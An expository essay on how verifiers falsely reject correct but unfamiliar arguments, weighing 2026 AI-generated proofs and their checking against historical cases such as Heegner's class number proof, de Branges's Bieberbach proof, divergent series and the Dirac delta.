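# False rejection of correct but unfamiliar arguments by strict verifiers

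## What a verifier does and the two ways it can be wrong

A false rejection happens when a person or program checks a correct argument and rejects it. This has often happened in mathematics. For decades, sometimes for more than a century, mathematicians and physicists got right answers from methods that nobody could justify by the standards of the day. Stricter colleagues barred or distrusted these methods, and later generations found sound foundations for them. This history became practically useful in the autumn of 2026, when AI laboratories began to release proofs faster than anyone could read them. Checkers have to be strict because some of these proofs are wrong, but a checker who rejects everything unfamiliar will also reject some correct mathematics, and may never find out.

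In October 2026, Dongryul Kim, a number theorist and postdoctoral researcher in London, encountered a proof released by OpenAI of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem about the shapes that polynomial equations define. The result bore directly on his work and spared him some technical difficulties. But the proof contained no intelligible explanation of why the result is true, and Kim did not know whether anyone understood it, according to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report. Nobody had verified the proof either, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), another summary of the same report, dated 28 November.

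Kim still has to decide what to do with the theorem. If he builds on it, his own theorems may rest on a mistake, but if he ignores it, he will keep working on difficulties that may no longer exist. He could also use it and label his results "assuming the theorem", as mathematicians often do with conjectures, but that only postpones the question.

### Verifiers and overseers

A verifier is a person, program or procedure that examines an argument and accepts or rejects it. Examples include a journal referee, a language model that looks for faults in another model's output, and the proof assistant Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The overseer is whoever uses verifiers to decide whether to rely on what an AI system produces. Kim, for example, is the overseer of his own use of the Hodge proof.

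The overseer and the verifier are easier to tell apart in a larger case. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind physicists' account of three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a mathematical object. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the five physicists on the committee judging the proof did not claim to fully understand its 1,147 written pages. They left the logic to Lean, which had about a million lines of code to check, and checked for themselves whether the formal statement matched the problem. On 10 November they declared themselves satisfied. The committee was the overseer and Lean verified the logic, but the physicists also acted as verifiers for the part that Lean could not do.

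An overseer with a flawless verifier can still be wrong about what to believe, because the verified theorem may be weaker than the claim it is meant to support. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, their statement of 25 November, that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish the claim. They had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post from the days after the committee released the Lean code, does not dispute the logic but objects that the official prize problem explicitly excludes this weak kind of existence unless it comes with further properties.

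Verifiers are used mostly because overseers cannot do the checking themselves, or cannot keep it up for long. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* gives the example of a letter in unfamiliar handwriting that arrives from Erode, in Tamil Nadu, with a purported proof inside. The town is presumably an allusion to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was born there. A mathematician needs hours of line-by-line study to learn whether the proof is any good. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 purported proofs, claiming full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, a hostile reply to that release, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that the cost of producing an argument has dropped to zero, while checking one still takes scarce human attention.

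Verifying a proof takes some time, though less than finding one, and the gap has grown. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours over its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and that formalisation and verification took another 17 hours. When Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, he published roughly 17 million lines of Lean code, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes, but no paper. He first said the written version ran to over 250,000 pages, then called that figure a joke; the real one is 60,000, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. An overseer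 who insisted on reading everything personally would in effect reject nearly all of it.

### The two errors in numbers

Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 arguments, 300 of which are correct. The base rate, meaning the share of arguments that are correct before any checking, is 30%. The verifier rejects 10% of the correct arguments and accepts 5% of the incorrect ones.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
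|---|---|---|---|
| Correct arguments | 270 | 30 (false rejections) | 300 |
| Incorrect arguments | 35 (false acceptances) | 665 | 700 |
| Total | 305 | 695 | 1,000 |

A verifier makes a false rejection when it rejects a correct argument and a false acceptance when it accepts an incorrect one. The false rejection rate is the share of correct arguments that the verifier rejects, here 30 out of 300. The false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect arguments that it accepts, here 35 out of 700.

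The overseer sees only two piles, 305 accepted arguments and 695 rejected ones, and cannot tell which arguments in each are correct. About 11.5% of the accepted arguments are wrong, more than double the 5% false acceptance rate, because incorrect arguments outnumbered correct ones from the start. About 4.3% of the rejected arguments are correct. People go on to work with the accepted arguments, so they have some chance of finding the mistakes, but the 30 correct arguments that were rejected mostly stay rejected.

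The overall rate of 10% can also obscure large differences between kinds of argument. Suppose 270 of the 300 correct arguments are familiar, meaning that they use the concepts, kinds of step and writing style that the verifier usually checks, and the other 30 are not. A verifier that accepts all 270 and none of the 30 would produce the results in the table above. Its false rejection rate is 10% overall, but 0% on familiar arguments and 100% on unfamiliar ones. Anyone who tested it only on familiar arguments, such as textbook proofs, would find no false rejections.

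### Completeness and soundness

Computer scientists have a matching pair of terms from the theory of interactive proofs, which László Babai and, separately, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. In their setting a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with limited power that some claim is true. The verifier has no reason to trust the prover, but may ask questions and may choose them at random. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a correct claim when the prover argues it honestly. Soundness means that the verifier does not accept an incorrect claim, whatever the prover tries. Both allow for a small probability of failure, and the definitions in *Short Quantum Games* put a number on each:

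- If the claim is true, some prover can get the verifier to accept with probability at least 1 − c, where c is the completeness error.
- If the claim is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept with probability greater than s, where s is the soundness error.

A standard example, which also appears in the introduction to *MIP\*=RE* (2020), concerns two networks of points and lines. The prover claims that they differ, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which network the shuffled copy came from. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover always answers correctly, so c is 0. If they are the same except for their labels, the prover can only guess, so s is 1/2. Over twenty rounds with fresh random choices, the chance of guessing correctly every time falls below one in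 a million. A prover that passes all twenty therefore gives the verifier strong grounds for believing the claim, without showing why it is true.

These terms fit the table closely but not exactly, because soundness must hold against every prover, while completeness requires only that *some* prover succeed. A verifier that accepts only one style of argument can therefore be perfectly complete, provided that every true claim has a proof in that style, and still reject every correct proof written in any other. Provers must then translate their proofs into the accepted style, which may be a fair requirement when a translation is available but a ruinous one when nobody yet knows how to produce it.

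A second mismatch is that soundness is about claims, whereas the table counts arguments. Someone who accepts a broken argument for a true claim has made a false acceptance without violating soundness. The Navier–Stokes release illustrates the difference. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. If he is right, the claim is true, but Lean's acceptance of the code does not verify the argument in the paper.

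Soundness is also easy to achieve on its own. A verifier that rejects everything has a soundness error of 0 and a completeness error of 1, the best and worst possible values. On the thousand arguments above, it would make no false acceptances and 300 false rejections, so 70% of its verdicts would be right. If only 30 of the thousand were correct, 97% of its verdicts would be right. It would still be useless, because an overseer could reject every argument without reading it. Similarly, a verifier that accepts everything has a completeness error of 0 and a soundness error of 1.

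Repetition works well for the two networks but helps less with real arguments. *Trust but Verify* (2026) applies the scheme to language models in both roles. In its ideal version, the chance of rejecting a true claim after T rounds is at most p^T, and the chance of accepting a false one is at most q^T, with p and q both below 1, so both errors approach zero as T grows. But the paper does not claim that actual models meet these guarantees. A model near the limit of its competence may reject good arguments and miss bad ones, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the verifier's verdicts fell to near chance.

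More rounds of verification might not have helped. The powers of p and q are correct only if each round gives a fresh chance of getting things right, and a verifier that lacks a concept in the first round will lack it in the twentieth. Using other verifiers helps only to a limited extent. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) describes asking two or three other models what is wrong with a promising argument. Their objections often save him time, but he does not treat their agreement as a vote, because their errors are not independent, and he reads the argument himself afterwards.

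### Errors, gaps, bad writing and unfamiliar ideas

A reader may give up on a proof and say "I can't follow this" for any of four different reasons, and only one of them shows that the argument is incorrect.

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) recounts David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". An error is a step whose conclusion does not follow from the reasons given for it. Mint, citing Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three preprints on 7 October because of a sign error. The error affected two of the preprints and invalidated the argument in the third, so a verifier would have been right to reject that argument.

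A gap is a step whose reasons are missing. By Hilbert's definition, almost every published human proof is full of gaps, since authors leave out what they expect readers to supply. A referee who complains of a gap could not fill it, which depends partly on the referee. An error and a gap can look identical on the page, because in both cases a line does not obviously follow from the ones before. The step is a gap rather than an error if there are lines that would justify it, and sometimes the only way to find out is to look for them.

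Complaining that a proof is badly written is also different from finding an error in it. A senior mathematician who tried to read one of the October papers on a favourite problem of his said that, as a journal editor, he would have sent it straight to the bin, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). He was objecting to the prose and had not found a mistake. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said of the 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript, "The paper is not written for humans," in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), though the mathematicians quoted there, as of 22 September, believed the proof to be technically correct.

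DeMillo and Lipton would reject this separation. In their view, a proof exists to convey understanding from one person to another, so unreadable machine output is not a proof and is effectively useless. They have a point about what mathematicians want from proofs, but their view goes too far as a rule for overseers. Kim is a counterexample because an argument he could not follow had already made his work easier, and what he needed to know was whether it was correct.

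The last of the four is an argument built on unfamiliar ideas, where the steps may be valid and even well explained but use concepts that the verifier has no rules for. The standard historical examples are these:

- Infinitesimals are quantities greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number, and early users of the calculus computed slopes and areas with them.
- Divergent series are infinite sums whose running totals never settle on a value, such as 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, to which mathematicians nevertheless assigned values and got useful results.
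- Oliver Heaviside's operational calculus solves differential equations by treating the instruction "differentiate" as if it were a number that one can multiply and divide by.
- The Dirac delta is a supposed function that equals zero everywhere except at a single point and yet encloses an area of exactly 1.

All four are rehabilitated methods, meaning that mathematicians first distrusted them for lack of rigour and later made them rigorous. They also show why unfamiliar ideas are hard to tell from errors. For example, no ordinary function can behave as the Dirac delta does, so a reader in the 1930s who knew only ordinary functions and took the definition literally would have found a plain mistake in it.

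A bare verdict of "reject" doesn't show whether the verifier encountered an error, a skipped step, impenetrable writing or an idea outside its range. For example, the Information Age article's author asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, about the October papers, and the model called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". That response might reflect any of the four problems. An overseer would discard an argument that contained an error, but would ask for a skipped step, order a rewrite of impenetrable writing, or find someone willing to learn an unfamiliar idea.

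There is little evidence so far that the famous AI proofs of 2026 depend on unfamiliar ideas. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. Ana Caraiani, Kim's supervisor at Imperial College London, sees the Riemann proof as largely a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people built, Vedomosti reports. Both proofs seem hard to follow more because they are long and poorly explained than because their concepts are strange. The Hodge proof may be a better example of unfamiliar ideas, but as of 28 November Kim could not say whether anyone understood it well enough to tell.

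## When a rejection counts as false

Rejecting an invalid argument is not a false rejection, even if the argument's conclusion is true. For example, a pupil might simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. The answer is right, but the same method turns 13/34 into 1/4, which is wrong. Among fractions smaller than 1 with two-digit numerators and denominators, crossing out the numerator's last digit and an equal first digit in the denominator gives the right value in exactly four cases: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98.

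If a pupil reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6s, a verdict of "wrong" could refer to the statement, the written argument, the method or the pupil. The statement that 16/64 equals 1/4 is true. The written argument is invalid because no rule of arithmetic allows its only step. The method of crossing out shared digits nearly always fails, so a teacher who sees it again can reject the working without doing the sum. The teacher also knows from earlier homework how reliable the pupil is, but that doesn't show whether this particular line is correct.

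People easily confuse these judgements. Without examining an argument, they decide that it must have been good because its conclusion turned out to be true, or that it must be bad because its author has been wrong before. Mathematicians have sometimes barred whole methods, but disputes over single manuscripts show more clearly how these judgements can differ.

### Heegner and the class number one problem

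Kurt Heegner's paper *Diophantine analysis and modular forms* (1952) solved a problem that went back to Carl Friedrich Gauss. Number theorists discounted the solution for about fifteen years before finding it sound.

The problem concerns factorisation. An ordinary whole number breaks up into primes in only one way, so 6 is only 2 × 3. This can fail in a larger number system. If √−5 is included, 6 is also (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks up any further. Each system built this way from the square root of a negative number has a class number, which measures how badly unique factorisation fails. The class number is one when factorisation is always unique.

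Nine such systems have class number one, and the last of them comes from √−163, as Goldfeld explains in *The Gauss Class Number Problem for Imaginary Quadratic Fields*. The number 163 also explains the well-known fact that x² − x + 41 is prime for every x from 1 to 40. A tenth system would produce a similar formula with a far longer run of primes. In 1934 Hans Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot proved that at most one more system could exist, but they could not rule it out. Harold Stark was still looking for it as a doctoral student in the 1960s, and in *The Gauss Class-Number Problems* (Stark, 2007) he recalls showing that it would have to involve a number with about ten million digits.

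Heegner used modular functions, which are functions of a complex variable with so much symmetry that their values at certain points are unexpectedly simple. The best-known of them, j, has the value −640,320³ at the point (1 + √−163)/2. Whenever the class number is one, j takes an integer value at a point belonging to the system. Heegner claimed that two more elaborate functions take integer values there too. If so, the system yields integers x and y that satisfy

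y² = 2x(x³ + 1).

This equation has only six integer solutions (x, y): (0, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 2), (1, −2), (2, 6) and (2, −6). They match the systems built on the square roots of −3, −11, −19, −43, −67 and −163. Shorter arguments account for the other three systems on the list, so there is no tenth.

Heegner's paper on the class number problem gave readers many reasons to stop early. It opened with the history of a different problem, about the areas of right-angled triangles with rational sides, and proved some surprising theorems about it before settling the class number problem abruptly. Bryan Birch, one of the mathematicians who later restored the paper's reputation, calls its style "amateurish and rather mystical" in *Heegner Points* (Birch, 2004). Many of the German terms were obsolete by 1952. Heegner's name didn't help either, because he was a private scholar who also worked on electronics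 and never held a university appointment, according to Patterson in *The life of Kurt Heegner*.

Bruno Schoeneberg, who reviewed Heegner's paper in 1954 for the German abstracting journal *Zentralblatt*, wrote that he could not understand the proofs in several places, but he did not claim to have found an error. By 1963 the common opinion was harsher. Stark reports that a conference in Boulder that year reaffirmed that Heegner was wrong. Stark had just come across the paper while working on his thesis, and he thinks the verdict was lucky for him, though perhaps not for mathematics, because it allowed him to graduate in 1964.

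### The gap that Heegner's critics saw

Critics in those years usually complained that Heegner had relied on an unproved conjecture. He took much of his material from Heinrich Weber's *Algebra*, a late nineteenth-century textbook. Weber had conjectured that one of his functions, evaluated at certain square roots, takes values in a smaller number system than expected. If Heegner's proof assumed this, it had a gap.

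Stark calls the assertion that Heegner's class number proof depended on Weber's conjecture "absolutely false". The mistake was easy to make, because Heegner used the conjecture in other parts of the paper and quoted Weber's results without proving them again. The subject had also been out of fashion for half a century, and in Birch's view nobody in 1952 knew Weber's book well enough to appreciate what Heegner had done. Birch eventually proved the conjecture too.

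Alan Baker and Stark published their own solutions in 1966 and 1967. Baker's proof was completely different from Heegner's, so it confirmed the result but left open whether Heegner's argument worked. Stark said his own proof did not settle that question either. His proof arrives at the same equations as Heegner's, but he invites anyone who thinks the two proofs are the same to read both papers.

Birch, Max Deuring and Stark re-examined Heegner's argument in 1968 and 1969 and restored its standing. In a second review of Heegner's paper, written in 2011, Samuel Patterson explains that two elaborate functions had been the main obstacle for readers, and that all three mathematicians found a way to avoid analysing them. In outline, the repaired argument starts from a number that satisfies a cubic equation with integer coefficients and shows that its fourth root satisfies one too. Comparing the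 coefficients of the two cubics then leads to y² = 2x(x³ + 1).

Stark put the word "gap" in quotation marks in the title of his 1969 paper, *On the "gap" in a theorem of Heegner*. By Patterson's account, he did not think there was a gap, and he gave the most elementary of the three treatments, with a long discussion of Weber's results. Stark remarked that Weber could have solved the problem sixty years earlier if he had noticed what followed from one of his own equations. A reader in 1952 who knew Weber's book well could therefore have made the repair without any later discovery.

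Birch and Stark describe Heegner's text a little differently. Birch writes that Heegner solved the problem "correctly but over succinctly". When he first read the paper in 1966, he had already heard that it was wrong, but as far as he could see the proof followed from results in Weber. He was not sure until the end of 1967, partly because he had to read Weber first and his German was poor. Stark is more emphatic that the famous gap was imaginary but more guarded about the printed proof, writing that the method "at the very least could be turned into a completely valid proof". Patterson adds that Heegner's hints are not all easy to complete and that some of the scepticism was justified.

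Birch describes the critics as rejecting a correct argument that was too compressed, while Stark's more cautious wording suggests the argument may still have needed work. Heegner's main idea holds up under both accounts. *The Class Number Problem*, a master's project (Kezuka, 2012), proves the theorem by following Stark's presentation of Heegner's approach, and *The Heegner–Stark theorem and Stark–Heegner points* (Caeiro and Darmon, 2025) credits the complete list to Heegner, Baker and Stark together.

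### Why the doubts were partly justified

Patterson's defence of the sceptics has little to do with Heegner's prose. Heegner was the first to use the full force of this theory on an open problem. Earlier authors had mostly used it to derive striking formulas, or had drawn conclusions that readers could confirm by other means. Heegner's readers could not do this, so they had to decide whether to trust the literature he cited.

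That literature contained real mistakes. *On the History of Hilbert's Twelfth Problem: A Comedy of Errors* (Schappacher, 1998) traces a false conjecture that David Hilbert made about these same number systems. Hilbert's authority kept anyone from correcting it for fourteen years, while a sound argument in the same area went unaccepted partly because its author was obscure.

The neglect did more harm than delaying one theorem by fifteen years. According to Birch, mathematicians also ignored Heegner's results about triangles, which were clearly correct, so nobody noticed that they contained the germ of a valuable new method. Birch developed it into the theory of Heegner points, which he named. Benedict Gross and Don Zagier used these points to prove a formula that, combined with an earlier theorem of Dorian Goldfeld's, solved Gauss's problem for every class number in 1985. Heegner had died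 in early 1965, before anyone established that he was right.

### De Branges and the Bieberbach conjecture

The other case went much faster. In 1916 Ludwig Bieberbach studied functions of the form

f(z) = z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + …

that make sense for every complex number z within distance 1 of zero and never send two such numbers to the same place. In a footnote he conjectured that the coefficient aₙ never has absolute value greater than n. He proved this for a₂ himself. By 1972 others had reached a₆, and there the matter stood, as Zorn (1986) recounts in *The Bieberbach Conjecture*.

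In early 1984 Louis de Branges of Purdue University completed a proof of Bieberbach's conjecture for all the remaining coefficients. His colleagues had several reasons to doubt it. Many of them doubted the conjecture itself, at least for odd coefficients from the nineteenth onwards, as de Branges (1985) notes in *A proof of the Bieberbach conjecture*. The manuscript was very long and contained minor mistakes. The proof came out of functional analysis, a background that many specialists in the conjecture did not share. De Branges had also announced mistaken results before, including a claimed proof in 1964 of the famous invariant subspace conjecture. Other people had added to the suspicion by publishing false proofs of Bieberbach's conjecture, one of them in a Soviet journal. According to Purdue News' *Purdue Professor Solves 68-Year-Old Math Problem* (1984), people generally expected somebody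 to find a subtle error in this proof too.

De Branges built on a method Charles Loewner introduced in 1923, which treats such a function as one moment in a continuous process, so that information about it can be carried along a time axis. He added carefully chosen weights to an inequality about the coefficients. With these weights, the inequality is plainly true at infinite time, and it stays true back to time zero provided that certain polynomials are never negative. At time zero it becomes a conjecture of N. A. Lebedev and I. M. Milin that implies Bieberbach's. Walter Gautschi, a computer scientist at Purdue, tested the polynomial condition numerically and got far enough to settle the first thirty coefficients. He then asked Richard Askey whether anyone had proved it for all cases. Askey and George Gasper had done so in 1976, for unrelated reasons.

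De Branges was due to visit Leningrad that spring under an exchange agreement between the American and Soviet academies. Milin and a seminar of specialists in the field were based there. For three weeks before de Branges arrived, E. G. Emel'ianov prepared the seminar by presenting one of de Branges's earlier papers, which contained part of the theory. The members then went through the proof in five sessions in April and May, each lasting late into the evening. By mid-May, less than three months after de Branges had finished the proof, they were convinced it was correct.

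The proof the seminar accepted differed somewhat from the one de Branges brought. Emel'ianov, the first to confirm the proof, found a variant that required no functional analysis, and Milin and a colleague accepted this variant. The seminar's preprint was 21 pages long. FitzGerald and Pommerenke (1985) simplified the argument again, and de Branges says that their version, which circulated in July and August, did much to win general acceptance. His own published proof, which differs from the seminar's, is 16 pages long. All of these versions keep Loewner's process and de Branges's weights, so a mathematician who rejected the original manuscript for its minor errors would have rejected the idea that solved the problem.

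### Declining to read

Most of the people who doubted de Branges in early 1984 had not found a fault in his proof, because they had not studied it. Leaving a correct proof unread can have the same practical result as rejecting it, even though a person who says "I haven't read it" has made no claim about the argument and can't be mistaken about it. ThatsMaths' *De Branges's Proof of the Bieberbach Conjecture* (2021) notes that anyone can post a paper online claiming to prove a famous conjecture, and that other mathematicians will probably ignore it unless the author is well known. If one of those papers is correct, its author gains little from nobody having called it wrong.

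It makes sense to count declining to read an argument as rejecting it whenever the overseer carries on as if the argument did not exist. An editor who discards a manuscript because of its prose has rejected it, and a senior mathematician said he would have done this with one of OpenAI's October papers. A manuscript in a queue that someone will actually work through is still awaiting a verdict.

Leaving unread work out of the count can hide most false rejections. Suppose the people in charge never open 200 of the earlier thousand arguments, including 60 of the 300 correct ones. The verifier examines the other 800 and, as before, rejects 10% of the correct ones, which is now 24 out of 240. The false rejection rate is then 10% for the verifier alone but 28%, or 84 out of 300, for the whole process.

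I think it was reasonable for someone who knew only de Branges's record and the history of false proofs not to read his manuscript. Suppose that 1,000 mathematicians with similar records claim proofs of famous conjectures, and that 10 of them are right. A reader who picks a manuscript at random has a 1% chance of finding a correct proof. But suppose that 8 of the 10 correct manuscripts, and only 40 of the 990 incorrect ones, come with striking evidence that is quick to check, such as a numerical test that settles two dozen new cases of the conjecture. A reader who opens only those 48 manuscripts will find a correct proof in one out of six. Those odds would easily justify spending five long evenings on a problem that had been open for 68 years.

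The numbers are invented, but whether it is sensible to refuse to read a proof does depend on the evidence. Refusing was sensible before Gautschi's results were available and much harder to defend afterwards. Each specialist may also reasonably wait for someone else to go first, and if all of them wait, nobody reads the proof. The Leningrad seminar broke the deadlock in 1984, partly because of a visit whose timing Purdue News describes as a remarkable coincidence, and Heegner had no such visit.

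### False rejections and unreasonable ones

These cases suggest that a rejection is false when the argument is correct or can be repaired with its main idea intact. Rejecting the cancelled sixes is not a false rejection, because the pupil's only idea was to cross out digits and no repair can keep it. Heegner's and de Branges's arguments both meet the condition, even if the original texts contained errors. Under a stricter definition, where any flaw justifies rejection, it would have been right to reject de Branges's manuscript. Rejecting the pupil's argument would count as false if the definition required only a true conclusion.

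The definition doesn't specify what counts as the main idea of an argument, and mathematicians can disagree about that, as Stark does with those who say that his proof and Heegner's are the same. It also doesn't limit how large the repair can be. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found a fatal error in it in 1890. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken still used some of Kempe's ideas when they proved the theorem with a computer in 1976. But it would be odd to call Heawood's rejection false, because the missing part of the proof was much harder than the part Kempe had supplied.

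A sensible requirement is that a competent specialist could repair the argument without a new idea as difficult as the original one. Heegner's argument meets this requirement because Weber's book already contained what the repair needed. The requirement is harder to apply when the repair requires concepts not yet invented, as with the Dirac delta in the 1930s.

Whether a rejection was false is also separate from whether it was unreasonable. Whether it was false depends on the argument, and may come to light decades later. It was unreasonable if the verifier had evidence that should have led to a different verdict, or could have got that evidence with effort proportionate to the stakes. A specialist who ignored de Branges in February 1984 made a false rejection but probably not an unreasonable one. Conversely, a teacher who marks the cancelled sixes wrong because she believes 16/64 isn't equal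 to 1/4 has correctly rejected a bad argument, but for a bad reason.

Some of Heegner's critics were reasonable and others were not. Schoeneberg truthfully reported in 1954 that he could not follow parts of the proof. Patterson suggests that Schoeneberg made no great effort, but his report left the question open for later readers. Other critics said that the class number proof depended on Weber's conjecture. A specialist could have tested this claim by working out which of Weber's results the proof used, yet it was still common in 1963, eleven years after the proof was published. The claim was worse than an honest failure to understand because it gave other people a reason not to read the proof.

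## How mathematicians used methods they could not yet justify

An overseer who cannot tell whether an argument is correct can accept it provisionally instead of believing or ignoring it. This means relying on the argument within stated limits, marking it as unproved, and being ready to withdraw that acceptance. Mathematicians and physicists have worked this way since antiquity. Their habits varied, and each protected them against some mistakes but not others.

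### Discovering by one method and proving by another

In the third century BC Archimedes wrote to Eratosthenes, a scholar in Alexandria, to explain how he had found some of his theorems. In the letter, which historians call *The Method*, he imagines cutting solids into thin slices and weighing the slices on a lever. To find the volume of a sphere of radius r, he compared it with a cone and a cylinder, both of height 2r and with bases of radius 2r. At a distance x from the top of the sphere and the tip of the cone, the slices of the three solids have areas π(2rx − x²), πx² and 4πr². The first two add up to 2πrx, and so

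2r × (sphere slice + cone slice) = x × (cylinder slice).

This is the condition for a lever to balance. If the sphere and cone slices hang at distance 2r on one side of the pivot, they balance the cylinder slice at distance x on the other. Archimedes then treated each solid as the sum of its slices. The whole cylinder acts as if its weight were at its middle, at distance r from the pivot, so the sphere and cone together must weigh half as much as the cylinder. Geometers already knew that the cone is a third of the cylinder, so the sphere must be a sixth of it, or 4πr³/3.

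Archimedes told Eratosthenes that a lever argument of this kind was not a proof. His published proof showed that the volume could be neither larger nor smaller than the stated value, because either assumption leads to a contradiction. That style of proof needs a value to start from, and he had found it with the lever argument.

He had good reason to keep the two apart, because slices can mislead. For example, a vertical line from the top corner of a triangle cuts it into two parts of different widths if that corner is not above the middle of the base. Every vertical slice of the left part has a partner of the same length in the right part, which seems to show that the two areas are equal. They are not, because the matching slices are spaced more widely in the wider part. Bonaventura Cavalieri, who built a geometry on slices in the 1630s, knew about this problem.

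Archimedes' habit of finding results by one method and proving them by another only helps people who eventually find the proof. It also hid the method of discovery from everyone who read only the proofs. *The Method* was lost to scholars until 1906, when Johan Ludvig Heiberg read it beneath the text of a medieval prayer book. Mathematicians had already reinvented its technique of slicing figures in the seventeenth century.

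The British mathematician Augustus De Morgan described the same division of labour in 1844. He conceded that many divergent series were safe to use only for discovering results that would be verified afterwards. *Divergent Series and Asymptotic Expansions, 1850-1900* (Davison, 2023) recounts that he also suspected the fiercest opponents of these series of using them this way in private.

### Checking results by independent calculation

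Leonhard Euler often had no proof to fall back on, so he calculated the same thing in another way. He gave values to divergent series by using formulas outside the range where they hold. For example, the formula

1/(1 + x)² = 1 − 2x + 3x² − 4x³ + …

is valid when x lies between −1 and 1. Putting x = 1 anyway gives 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … the value 1/4, although its running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on, swinging ever more widely.

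In 1749 Euler compared values like this one with the sums of ordinary series. The sum 1 − 1/4 + 1/9 − 1/16 + … is π²/12, and dividing 1/4 by it gives 3/π². Other powers gave similar ratios, and Euler found one formula that fitted them all:

(1 − 2^(s−1) + 3^(s−1) − …) / (1 − 2^(−s) + 3^(−s) − …) = −(s − 1)! (2^s − 1) cos(πs/2) / ((2^(s−1) − 1) π^s).

The example above is the case s = 2. Euler had fitted the formula to whole numbers, so trying more of them would have been a weak test. He tried fractions instead, using his earlier extension of the factorial to them. At s = 1/2 the two series are identical, so the right-hand side should equal 1, and it does. At s = 3/2 he compared the two sides as decimals, and they agreed. He offered the general formula as a conjecture, and Bernhard Riemann proved an equivalent one in 1859.

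This kind of check is reliable only to the extent that the two calculations are independent. De Morgan examined the series 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + …. The formula 1/(1 − x) = 1 + x + x² + … gives it the value −1 at x = 2, while a comparison with the area under the curve 2^x gives it an infinite value. De Morgan was willing to accept two values, one for series that came from algebra and one for series that came from areas. If anyone found a third, he said, mathematicians should abandon divergent series or at least severely restrict them.

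There is a third. The series

x + (3x² − x) + (7x⁴ − 3x²) + (15x⁸ − 7x⁴) + …

adds up to 0 for every x from 0 up to but not including 1, and at x = 1 its terms are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Davison takes this example from G. H. Hardy's textbook of 1949 and observes that De Morgan apparently never thought of using anything but a power series. His algebraic calculations had agreed with one another because they all started from the same kind of formula.

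Ambiguities like this led Augustin-Louis Cauchy and Niels Henrik Abel to turn against divergent series in the 1820s. In a letter of 1826 Abel called them, in the usual English translation, "the invention of the devil". But he also wrote that most of the results obtained with them were correct, which he found very strange, and that he was looking for the reason. Cauchy kept using them, and in 1843 he published a paper on a legitimate use of divergent series, in which he admitted that he did not understand why one approximation was so good.

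The approximation that puzzled Cauchy came from Stirling's series for factorials:

n! ≈ √(2πn) (n/e)^n × (1 + 1/(12n) + 1/(288n²) − …).

The series in brackets diverges for every n, as Thomas Bayes showed in a letter published in 1763. Yet the three terms printed here give 3,628,810 for 10!, whose true value is 3,628,800. Adding more terms improves the answer at first, then makes it worse. A user can bound the error but cannot make it as small as desired.

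George Gabriel Stokes, a physicist at Cambridge, could check his results more independently, against laboratory measurements. In the middle of the century he took integrals for measurable quantities, turned them into divergent series and kept the first few terms. His mathematical justification was weak, but the numbers agreed with the measurements. This was better evidence than a second calculation, which could share the first one's assumptions, but it was available only for quantities that somebody had measured. Davison found nobody who developed Stokes's mathematics further and very few who used it.

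Henri Poincaré and Thomas Stieltjes supplied the missing theory separately in 1886. In Poincaré's definition, a series a₀ + a₁/x + a₂/x² + … represents a function asymptotically if, for each fixed number of terms, the error becomes negligible compared with the last term's power of 1/x as x grows. The series doesn't have to converge. This explains Abel's strange fact, since a series can fail to converge as more terms are added at a fixed x and still give a good approximation when only a few terms are kept at a large x.

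### Using an object only where it can be eliminated

The physicist Paul Dirac used the delta function, written δ(x) when its spike is at x = 0, in quantum mechanics from the late 1920s. He avoided the contradiction in its definition by using δ only as a factor inside an integral, as McCullough-Benner (2022), in *Applying Unrigorous Mathematics*, explains. There it obeys a simple rule for any continuous function f:

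∫ f(x) δ(x) dx = f(0).

The delta function appears on the left side of the rule but not on the right, so a calculation that follows the rule ends in an ordinary formula. Dirac regarded δ as a shorthand that he could always do without, though the equations would be more cumbersome. His restriction also let him avoid awkward questions, such as how large δ is at zero.

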